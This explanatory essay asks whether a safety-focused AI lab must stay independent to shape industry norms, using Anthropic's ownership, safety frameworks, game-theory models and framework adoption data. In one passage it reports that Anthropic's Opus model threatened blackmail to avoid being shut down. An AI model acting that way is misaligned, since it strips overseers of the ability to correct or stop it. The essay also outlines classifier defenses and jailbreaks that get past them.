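# Does a safety-focused AI lab have to stay independent to influence industry norms?

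## What counts as a safety-focused lab, an industry norm and independence?

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude family of AI models, has long argued that a developer worried about the dangers of AI should compete at the front of the field instead of standing aside. It argues that if such a company adopts careful practices and still does well, its competitors will come under pressure to match them. Anthropic calls this a race to the top. This depends on the company being able to choose its own practices and stick to them, which has become harder to check as Anthropic has grown. On November 19, 2026, it sold shares to the public for the first time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, put Amazon and Google's combined stake that morning at 28%. Both companies sell models that compete with Claude.

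### Frontier labs and their owners

A frontier lab is a company, or a unit of a company, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write, program, analyze documents and carry out tasks on a computer, whereas older systems did a single job, such as recognizing faces. Training and running a general-purpose model takes compute, meaning chips and data-center capacity. During training, many thousands of specialized chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers inside the model to improve its output. Answering customers' requests also uses chips, so a lab's computing costs rise as people use its models more.

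OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) says the company needs compute, distribution and capital to meet demand. It announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The labs have promised to spend far more than that. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a July report that put OpenAI's chip and data-center commitments above $665 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's prospectus, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Very few companies can supply money or chips on this scale, and several of those that can are building rival models.

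Five labs matter most here. Their ownership stood as follows in December 2026.

- **Anthropic** trades on the Nasdaq exchange. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. Under the arrangements in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a body of financially disinterested trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of the board, the founders hold just over half the votes on most other matters, and the shares of Amazon and Google carry no vote.
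- **OpenAI**, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private and plans to list in 2027. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it.
- **Google DeepMind** is a unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014.
- **SpaceXAI** is the former xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026 and listed in June, and the AI business took its new name in July, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). Musk holds about 84% of SpaceX's votes, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described talks to merge SpaceX with his car company, Tesla.
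- **Meta**, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, builds its models in-house. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls it through shares with extra votes.

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia appear throughout as partners, and all three have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft are cloud providers, which means they rent out computing power over the internet. They also resell the labs' models to their customers. Nvidia designs the chips that much of the industry uses. Google owns one frontier lab and is an investor in, and supplier to, another.

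A safety-focused lab is a frontier lab that gives reducing the risks of advanced AI as a main reason it exists. Anthropic is the chief example. It told investors that its purpose under its charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity. OpenAI uses similar language in its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The label describes a lab's stated purpose and doesn't rate its conduct. After reading Anthropic's prospectus, Mowshowitz thought the company had played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

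### Promises, practices and legal duties

An industry norm is a practice that most frontier labs follow or feel obliged to explain why they don't, whether or not a law requires it. Running a safety test can still be a norm if a lab that skips it publishes its reasons, but not if labs can skip it without anyone asking why.

Norms vary in how firmly they hold, from a promise a lab has published, to a practice it actually follows, to a legal duty that binds it whether or not it agrees. Safety frameworks, the best-known candidate for a norm among frontier labs, show all three degrees. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on how it tests models for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it then applies. Anthropic issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI,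 counted 11 other companies that had since adopted something similar. These policies are promises, while the filters and security measures that the companies actually run are practices. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have begun to make publishing a framework a legal duty.

A lab can drop a commitment without weakening the safeguards it already has in place. Under Anthropic's early policies, if a model reached a defined level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place, and it would pause development and deployment if it could not get them ready in time. Version 3.0 of the policy, released on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would only let less careful developers take the lead. It lowered none of its existing protections, including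 the ASL-3 safeguards it had activated in May 2025, which include software that screens users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). Under the new version, Anthropic committed to keeping those safeguards regardless of what its competitors do.

The change that day weakened Anthropic's published commitments but left its safeguards as they were, though its safeguards may suffer later. Williams and Freund were less worried than others about the lost commitment to pause. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would do so, and an escape clause had made the commitment depend on what competitors did. They still judged that dropping it made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking a public promise brings scrutiny that a company would rather avoid. Anthropic also moved a demanding security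 standard, meant to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

Companies can also easily rewrite their promises. Anthropic had reached version 3.3 of the policy by late May 2026, three months after version 3.0. A company cannot revise a law this way, but the new laws mainly require developers to create and publish a framework for catastrophic risks, and developers still have a good deal of choice about what goes into it.

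A lab influences a norm to the extent that rivals or lawmakers adopt, keep or strengthen a practice because of something the lab did, when they would otherwise have done so later or not at all. Acting first is weak evidence of influence. Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, but all three companies faced the same public worries and the same governments, and those pressures could have led each of them to adopt a framework. A lab can also weaken a norm. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would treat version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

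### Independence of ownership, of resources and of voice

"Independent" can mean any of three things, and a lab can be independent in one sense but not the others.

Independence of ownership means that no other company can appoint the lab's board or overrule its decisions. The size of a company's stake is a poor guide to whether it has that power. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the business when OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. Only the Foundation holds the special voting rights to appoint every director and replace any of them at any time, so Microsoft can do neither despite its slightly larger stake. By this test, OpenAI and Anthropic are independent. Google DeepMind and the AI operations of SpaceX and Meta are not, because their parent companies can overrule them.

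Independence of resources means that a lab could lose any one funder, cloud provider or sales channel and still compete. Google DeepMind lacks this independence despite having access to one of the largest stocks of chips in the world, because it depends on a single owner that it could not replace. Anthropic depends on several companies. It has signed for computing capacity with Amazon, with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and with SpaceX, a direct rival, and it sells Claude through all three of the largest clouds. Spreading contracts limits the damage that any one supplier could do, but it does not by itself show that Anthropic could do without Amazon or Google. From January to September 2026, about 44% of its revenue came from sales through the cloud providers' marketplaces.

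Independence of voice means the lab can take public positions that its owners or partners oppose. For example, a lab might say that governments should restrict a product its largest investor sells, or that the industry should build more slowly even though the lab's suppliers want to rent out more data centers.

A newspaper can be independent in some ways and not others. A family that owns its paper outright has independence of ownership, but if one advertiser provides most of the revenue, the paper lacks independence of resources, and its editors may learn to avoid criticizing that advertiser. A paper owned by a conglomerate may have a voice without independence of ownership, printing what it likes about its parent for as long as the parent allows it. Frontier labs can differ in the same ways. OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own directors, or have bodies set up to choose them, and both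 still rely on a handful of suppliers. A unit of a large company could in principle speak more freely than either, if its parent let it.

### Buying a lab and backing one

In an acquisition, the buyer takes control of the company and can appoint the board, set the budget, dismiss the leadership, decide what the researchers may publish and fold the business into its own. It needs no contract clause to do this, because an owner can decide anything that hasn't been expressly reserved. The seller can bargain for promises beforehand, but after the sale it has to rely on the buyer to keep them or on a court to enforce them. xAI stopped being a separate company within months of its sale to SpaceX, though the change of owner mattered less than usual because Musk already ran both companies.

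In a partnership, a large technology company gives a lab money, computing power or distribution without buying control of it. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a study of the three largest such deals: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Its staff found that the technology companies received significant equity and some rights to share revenue. The labs received large amounts of discounted computing power and agreed to spend billions of dollars on their investors' cloud services, which returned part of the money to the investors. The three deals had involved more than $20 billion of investment when the staff reported. By Lichtenberg's count, Amazon and Google had put roughly $51 billion into Anthropic alone by the time of its listing.

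An owner can order a lab to drop a policy, while a partner can only ask. If the lab refuses, the partner can use its contractual rights or be less generous in the next deal. The prospect of a less generous deal can give the partner a lot of leverage. The FTC's staff warned that moving to another cloud or type of chip can take a long time, and that some contracts restrict a lab's dealings with other providers. They also found that partners can see sensitive information about a lab's technology and finances, which one cloud company described as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure." Some of the deals also gave the partner certain "control" rights, which blurs the line between backing a lab and owning it.

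Some observers think the line between investing in a lab and controlling it has nearly disappeared. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, argued that the technology giants avoid taking controlling stakes only because control would raise red flags. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it opened its study, said in the week of Anthropic's listing that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are each its investor, customer, distributor and competitor, and that the resulting conflicts are hard to foresee or prevent. This evidence shows that a partner would have the means to try to change a safety decision, but not that any partner has ever changed one.

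Two testable claims about Anthropic's influence follow from these distinctions. The first is that a takeover would end it. If so, the influence must depend on something a new owner would remove, such as the freedom to criticize the industry or turn down a profitable contract, and labs inside larger companies should have changed norms much less than Anthropic has. The second is that dependence on partners has already weakened it. If so, Anthropic should have softened its positions or kept quiet where its partners' interests were at stake, or rivals and lawmakers should have begun to discount what it says because of who pays for its chips.

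The claims are in tension. If dependence has already taken away most of Anthropic's influence, a takeover could reduce it little further. But if Anthropic has kept its influence while relying this heavily on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, independence of resources matters less than its critics suppose, and the case against a takeover has to rest on ownership and voice.

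## How is one careful lab supposed to change its rivals?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the race to the top his company's "theory of change", or how it expects its own conduct to change what others do. In November 2024 he explained it on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), using the example of interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Anthropic put one of its first teams on this work, got no commercial use out of it for three or four years, and published the results. Other companies then set up interpretability teams too. Amodei thought some were inspired by the research and others feared looking less responsible than Anthropic. He also asked recruits who had come for the interpretability work to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. When rivals catch up, Anthropic loses a selling point and has to find a new one.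 Amodei welcomes this because he wants to "bid up the importance of doing the right thing".

Interpretability is an easy case, and the explanation of why rivals took it up comes from Amodei himself. A research team costs a company much less than a delayed launch or a lost contract, and the research may one day improve the product. The argument also has to hold for safeguards that hurt a company's business.

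It also assumes that the careful lab must build models about as capable as anyone's. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives research reasons for this: some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, some safety methods work only on large models, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require experiments on them. *The Checklist*, an essay on Anthropic's safety work, describes staying close to the frontier as "perhaps our top priority", subject to the limits in the company's safety framework.

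These are reasons for a lab to have frontier models to study, but they don't explain why its competitors would listen to it. Matuschak complained in *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the 2023 essay, that the essay never discusses whether or why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. The most likely reason they would is commercial. A rival can ignore a safeguard on a weak model, because it worries about how much business the safeguard would lose it when customers are comparing the best models. A lab far behind the leaders also can't take many customers or researchers from them.

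### Four channels of influence

One way to influence a rival is by example. A lab adopts an expensive safeguard, keeps releasing competitive models and publishes enough detail for others to copy the safeguard. A rival will then struggle to convince its staff or a regulator that the safeguard would ruin the company. Amodei claimed this kind of influence for Anthropic's safety framework at a 2025 Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

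In principle, a lab doesn't need any kind of independence to set an example. A unit of Google could show that a filter is affordable just as well as Anthropic could, if Google let it run the filter. But the demonstration may be less persuasive if a rich parent company is paying, because a rival without one can reply that its situation is different.

Competition puts labs that lag on safety at a disadvantage. Customers may prefer the safer product, researchers may prefer the more careful employer, and journalists may ask the other labs why they haven't done the same. Customers probably exert the least pressure of the three. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, pointed out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that buyers can't reward safety they can't judge, and that even experts find the risks of a complex AI system hard to measure.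 Many of the people a failure would harm also aren't customers.

Hiring puts more direct pressure on a rival, but it depends on the lab being independently owned. If Google owned Anthropic, a researcher who left Google's own lab for Anthropic would still be working for Google. OpenAI and Meta would still worry about losing staff to Anthropic, but Google hardly would.

A lab can also test a safety practice before regulators require it. Officials need to know what the practice costs, where it fails and how to word the rule, and a company that already uses it can tell them. Once the practice is required by law, the lab's rivals have to bear its cost too. Drug companies also profit from getting to market early, but they don't race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible reason was that regulation, liability and market pressure penalize them for failures.

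Any lab can run the trial, whoever owns it, and the resulting law still binds the lab if it is later sold. Large companies also ask for rules. In 2018, Microsoft called for regulation that would make companies invest in reducing the risks of facial recognition, an example that Askell and colleagues used. A large company may support a rule that suits its interests, so a lab's independence matters more when the rule would hurt its owner.

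A lab's leaders can also argue in public, by publishing embarrassing results, warning about the industry and campaigning for laws. Fortune (2025) described Anthropic doing this. In May 2025 the company reported that versions of its Opus model had threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down, and the next month Amodei took up AI policy in a *New York Times* opinion piece. Such campaigning needs independence of voice above all, and it can anger suppliers. By August an Nvidia spokesperson had told Fortune that lobbying for "regulatory capture" was not a race to the top. Anthropic stood by its support for export controls, which limit where Nvidia can sell its best chips. A lab that could buy chips from only one company would have to think hard before provoking it, so independence of voice depends partly on independence of resources.

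### Two labs and one safeguard

An example with illustrative numbers shows when a rival would copy a lab's safeguard. Lab A and Lab B sell similar models and, for now, care only about profit. A lab that adopts the safeguard spends 2 on staff and chips and loses 1 from customers who go elsewhere while the launch is delayed, for a total cost of 3. A lab that skips the safeguard when the other has it loses 4 in customers, recruits and reputation. If neither lab has it, neither loses anything, because there is no more careful company to compare them with.

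| Cost to Lab B | Lab A has the safeguard | Lab A lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Lab B adopts it | 3 | 3 |
| Lab B skips it | 4 | 0 |

If one lab has the safeguard, the other spends 3 to match it or loses 4 by refusing, so it adopts the safeguard too. If one lab lacks it, the other saves 3 by also going without. Both labs having the safeguard is therefore a stable outcome, but so is neither having it, and if neither has it, neither can profit by adopting it first. One lab has to spend 3 for a reason other than profit, as a safety-focused lab says it is willing to do.

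Now suppose the race tightens and customers leave faster during a delay, raising the cost of the delay from 1 to 3. Matching A now costs B 5, while refusing still costs 4. B refuses, and A pays for a safeguard that nobody copies. B switches from matching to refusing once the delay costs more than 2.

B may also have to decide before it knows whether A will keep its word. Askell and colleagues treated responsible development as a problem of this kind, in which each company weighs the value of each outcome by how likely it thinks the others are to cooperate. In the original example, suppose B thinks A will keep the safeguard with probability *p*. Skipping the safeguard then gives B an expected loss of 4*p*, and adopting it gives a certain loss of 3, so B adopts it only if *p* is above three quarters. At 90%, the expected loss from skipping is 3.6 and B adopts the safeguard, but at 60% it is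 2.4 and B doesn't.

Ownership could change most of these figures. A parent company that can overrule A's managers gives B a reason to doubt A's promise, and if *p* fell from 90% to 60%, B would no longer follow. The penalty of 4 depends partly on somebody pointing out that B lacks the safeguard, which A's new owner might discourage if its other products lacked it too. If the owner also sold A's models through its cloud business, each week of delay would cost it more, and A might never go first. But a rich owner can more easily afford the cost of 3. If it puts the safeguard into products that hundreds of millions of people use, customers may come to expect it everywhere, which would raise the penalty for omitting it above 4.

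### A test from the chemical industry

The penalty for skipping a safeguard also depends on whether outsiders can tell who really has it. The American chemical industry is a test of what happens when they can't. In 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked gas that killed thousands of people, and public opinion turned against the whole industry. In 1989 its trade association set up Responsible Care, a program with ten principles and more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership. The program specified procedures but not how far to cut pollution. Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association never expelled a company for falling short.

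King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether companies in the Responsible Care program cleaned up faster than companies outside it. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry.

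In the simpler statistical model, members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant in a stricter model that compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. Members had also started out dirtier than similar companies. King and Lenox suggested that joining helped some of them hide poor performance, because outsiders could not easily tell a company that had adopted the program only on paper from one that had changed its plants.

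Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought King and Lenox's study was hard to interpret because it relied on poor production data and companies choose whether to join. They corrected for that choice using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, and again found that plants in the program did not cut their pollution relative to comparable plants outside it. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to the size of their workforce, was 7% to 9% higher. By 2002 the industry had changed the program. It responded to the research by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security program with outside verification (The Duke Chronicle, 2002).

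One result in the first study is more encouraging for the race to the top. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990 because companies outside the program did. King and Lenox thought Responsible Care might have drawn the attention of campaigners and communities to those companies. If so, a visible standard can put pressure on firms that never adopted it, even while sheltering some members. The timing alone can't prove this, since other pressures on polluters could have grown in the same years.

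King and Lenox contrasted the program with the nuclear industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute covered fewer companies and had behind it a government regulator that could, and once did, order a plant to shut down. Frontier labs are also few, which makes them easier to watch. But the law required the chemical companies to report their emissions, and King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. A safety-focused lab may therefore achieve little by persuading rivals to publish a similar policy unless outsiders can check what they do.

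### Does a careful lab speed up the race it joins?

The main objection to the race to the top is that a safety-focused lab speeds up the AI race by entering it. The lab becomes another strong competitor, attracts money and talent, and gives other labs a reason to hurry.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this objection mathematically. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers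 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows how capable it or any other team is, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, the risk is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five.

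On these figures, a careful newcomer that joins two existing teams raises the risk from 50% to 67% unless it changes something else. To get back to 50%, it would have to lower enmity from 1 to two thirds or raise *µ* from 1 to 1.5. A higher *µ* means that skimping on precautions gives less of an advantage, and cheaper safeguards would have this effect. The formula is also an argument for takeovers, since merging three teams into two brings the risk back down to 50%. Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging mergers as the most useful way to reduce the number of competitors. In the version of the model where each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk instead, but only when capability matters a lot.

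The model has no customers, job applicants or lawmakers. Only the winner's precautions count, so a team can't influence the outcome by setting an example and then losing. Askell and colleagues worked with a looser picture, in which companies meet again and again and can build trust or lose it. They identified five things that make cooperation more likely:

- more confidence that others will cooperate
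- a larger gain when everyone does
- a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone
- a smaller gain from exploiting others' cooperation
- a larger loss when nobody cooperates

A safety-focused lab can try to affect any of these. The two papers also seem to disagree about openness. Askell and colleagues thought transparency about a company's intentions and actions would build trust, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger rises when teams learn how capable they and their rivals are. A lab can reconcile the two by publishing its safety practices but not how it makes its models more powerful. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress.

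More recent work suggests that a lab's distance from the front affects whether it can slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), prompted by Amodei's call that September to slow development, models two profit-seeking firms that continuously choose their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. In the pattern of behavior it studies, the firm in front races until it is a chosen distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up, while the firm behind never pauses. If real labs behave this way, only a lab at or near the front could offer to pause, which supports Anthropic's case for being there.

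Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, found a similar pattern among human players. They paired up volunteers and had them choose each round between a safe move worth one step of progress and an unsafe move worth one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately but raised the player's risk of a setback at the end. Contrary to the preregistered predictions, players took no fewer risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. Among 338 players, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe move was that the opponent had just made one. Players also tended to take more risks when they were behind, and were more likely to switch to a safe move after their opponent made one. The experiment therefore lends some support both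 to the race to the top and to the objection, although the players were volunteers in a short game and these last findings about their behavior came from exploring the data afterwards.

Anthropic's history partly supports the objection. Members of its founding team helped develop the scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve predictably with size and data, and the same team led the training of OpenAI's GPT-3. The 2023 essay conceded that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology and called the trade-off difficult. Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 but held back its release. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay lasted roughly six months, that it probably had real commercial costs, and that it was partly due to doubt about whether Anthropic wanted to "kick off a race".

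The usual reply is that others would have raced anyway. In a passage that the forum commenter kouteiheika quotes, Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. The events of 2022 partly support this, since Anthropic held Claude back and the commercial race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT. But Anthropic could still have made the race faster by competing afterwards, and some of its founders had helped build the models that came before ChatGPT.

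The reply also creates a problem for the race to the top. It requires Anthropic to have little influence on how fast its rivals go but considerable influence on how careful they are. Both could be true. Several large companies and their chip supplies may set the pace, so that one more competitor changes little, while a safety practice may need only one company to try it first. But a defender has to show this rather than assume that rivals copy only the good habits.

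Evidence about timing would help separate the two views. If Anthropic speeds up the race, rivals should bring forward launches or raise spending soon after a new Claude model takes the lead, and should give that reason in their internal records. If they would have raced anyway, their launches should follow the arrival of new chips and data centers, whatever Anthropic does. It also matters where Anthropic's funding would otherwise have gone, since money diverted from another frontier lab adds less to the race than money new to the field. Periods when Anthropic held back or fell behind would be especially informative, but the 2022 delay is a single case. Timing could also help test for a race to the top. The best evidence would be a rival adopting a burdensome safety practice soon after Anthropic did, before any law or accident pushed it to, and keeping the practice when it began to fall behind.

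## Did other companies copy Anthropic's safety policy?

Eleven companies followed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with frameworks of their own, but most of them also had a government deadline to meet, and outside groups were offering to help them write one. When Anthropic announced its policy in 2023, it hoped that other developers would write similar ones, and that these would become voluntary standards or feed into law. In February 2026 it judged that this had largely happened, and it presents the policy as a successful "race to the top".

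### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

Safety frameworks rely mostly on if-then rules. If a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability, the company must add a protection it chose in advance. These rules are most developed for biological weapons.

One threshold in the version of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic had to protect any model that reached this threshold to the ASL-3 standard (AI Safety Level 3). The standard has two parts, one on misuse by customers and one on theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Theft matters because a thief who has the weights can run the model without any of Anthropic's filters.

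In October 2024, Anthropic outlined a plan for the customer half with four layers of defense. Access controls let vetted users, such as a laboratory with a good reason to ask about pathogens, work under looser rules than the public. Classifiers, which are AI models trained to spot dangerous material, score each question and then the answer as Claude writes it, so the system can step in partway. Other software reviews conversations afterwards, using a cheap model to pick out suspicious ones for a stronger model to examine. When somebody finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past these defenses, staff retrain the classifiers to catch it.

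Applying the rules takes judgment, even though they look mechanical. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

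OpenAI and Google DeepMind have much the same kind of safety policy but use different terms, as the extracts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) show. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model reaches the Critical level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has Critical Capability Levels, one of which covers models that could help attackers with low to medium resources cause severe additional harm.

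### Twelve frameworks in just over two years

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks for severe risks in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. Two companies published their frameworks later in 2024 and seven in 2025, with most of the seven publishing around the time of the Paris summit.

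The table groups the twelve companies by who owned them when they published their frameworks. The last column gives each framework's rating from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI.

| Company | Ownership at the time | First framework | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | September 2023 | 34% |
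| OpenAI | Independent | December 2023 | 33% |
| Magic | Independent | 2024 | 11% |
| Cohere | Independent | February 2025 | 8% |
| xAI | Independent, under Elon Musk | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | Unit of Alphabet | May 2024 | 20% |
| Naver | Large technology company | 2024 | 10% |
| Meta | Large technology company | February 2025 | 21% |
| Microsoft | Large technology company | February 2025 | 18% |
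| Amazon | Large technology company | February 2025 | 18% |
| Nvidia | Large technology company | 2025 | 16% |
| G42 | Abu Dhabi technology group | February 2025 | 24% |

The two earliest frameworks came from independent labs. After that, ownership was a poor guide to who published or when. Google DeepMind published third, ahead of three independent labs, and xAI and Cohere published in the same month as Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

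The record of the companies that signed the commitment in Seoul also doesn't suggest that having a parent company stops a lab from adopting a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six signatories that hadn't published one: the start-ups 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research center in Abu Dhabi. Two large companies did less than the commitment asked. IBM summarized its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Half of the ten independent labs that signed have published a full framework, compared with six of the eight large technology companies, though the groups are small and the sorting is rough. A large company may even find it easier to adopt a framework, since it already employs people to write and review policies.

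### Imitation or a government deadline?

The later adopters' publication dates best fit the explanation that they were responding to governments. They could have imitated Anthropic at any time from September 2023, but most waited about seventeen months and published when a promise to governments fell due. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025. All twelve companies that published one had signed the Seoul commitments, while Stelling and colleagues name two leading Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, that neither signed nor published. Several signatories ignored the commitments, which may be because there was no penalty for doing so.

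The Seoul summit can't explain OpenAI's framework, which came out three months after Anthropic's and five months before the summit. Google DeepMind's case is less clear. Anthropic counts it among the companies that followed "within a few months", but it published eight months after Anthropic, in the week before the summit. Governments had also been asking for something similar for a while, and Britain had asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies before the summit it held at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

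METR is a third possible cause. It had the idea before Anthropic adopted it, has written sample frameworks, and offers to advise any lab that wants help. SaferAI helped write G42's framework. A company could therefore have arrived at something like Anthropic's policy by talking to the same advisers.

Williams and Freund think that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. METR may also have played a large role. An adviser can more easily persuade a hesitant company with a leading competitor's working policy than with only a proposal, and Anthropic supplied that policy. How much this mattered depends on how soon another lab would have volunteered to go first. OpenAI moved so quickly that it might have done so within months, but its speed could equally be a sign that Anthropic's announcement had put pressure on it.

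If companies had worked mainly from Anthropic's document, we would expect their frameworks to share some of its unusual features as well as the common ones. METR found safeguards on release in all twelve policies, measures to protect model weights in eleven, and capability thresholds in nine. Nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. The Seoul commitments also called for these elements.

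Anthropic's internal checks spread much less. It has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who approves relevant training and release decisions and oversees the policy. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero on having such an officer. Ten scored zero on having an oversight body outside the board, which in Anthropic's case is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Only Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, to discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. This pattern looks more like companies meeting a common specification than copying the best example among them, though they may have read Anthropic's policy and left out the parts that would constrain their executives.

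During 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each applied stronger safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues cite Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. These safeguards cost money and sometimes block legitimate users, so they are a better sign of a norm than a published document. Anthropic applied its safeguards first, but all three labs reached a similar level of capability within a few months of one another, and each had a framework that called for a response. The frameworks seem to have worked as intended, but we can't tell from the timing whether OpenAI and Google would have released their models without these safeguards if Anthropic had.

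Anthropic probably influenced OpenAI directly, and Google DeepMind to some extent. It more likely influenced most of the others through governments. By the time officials met the companies in Seoul, three leading labs had published safety frameworks, so the rest could not easily argue that publishing one was impossible. If governments did play this role, the competitive pressure central to the "race to the top" explains less of the spread than Anthropic's account suggests.

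### What the copies left out

Stelling and colleagues judged the frameworks against risk management methods that industries such as aviation and nuclear power have used for decades. They drew up 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyzes them and sets limits, what safeguards it applies, and who inside the company is responsible. Each criterion had a checklist and a score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" it. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored the last, and two more checked the results for consistency.

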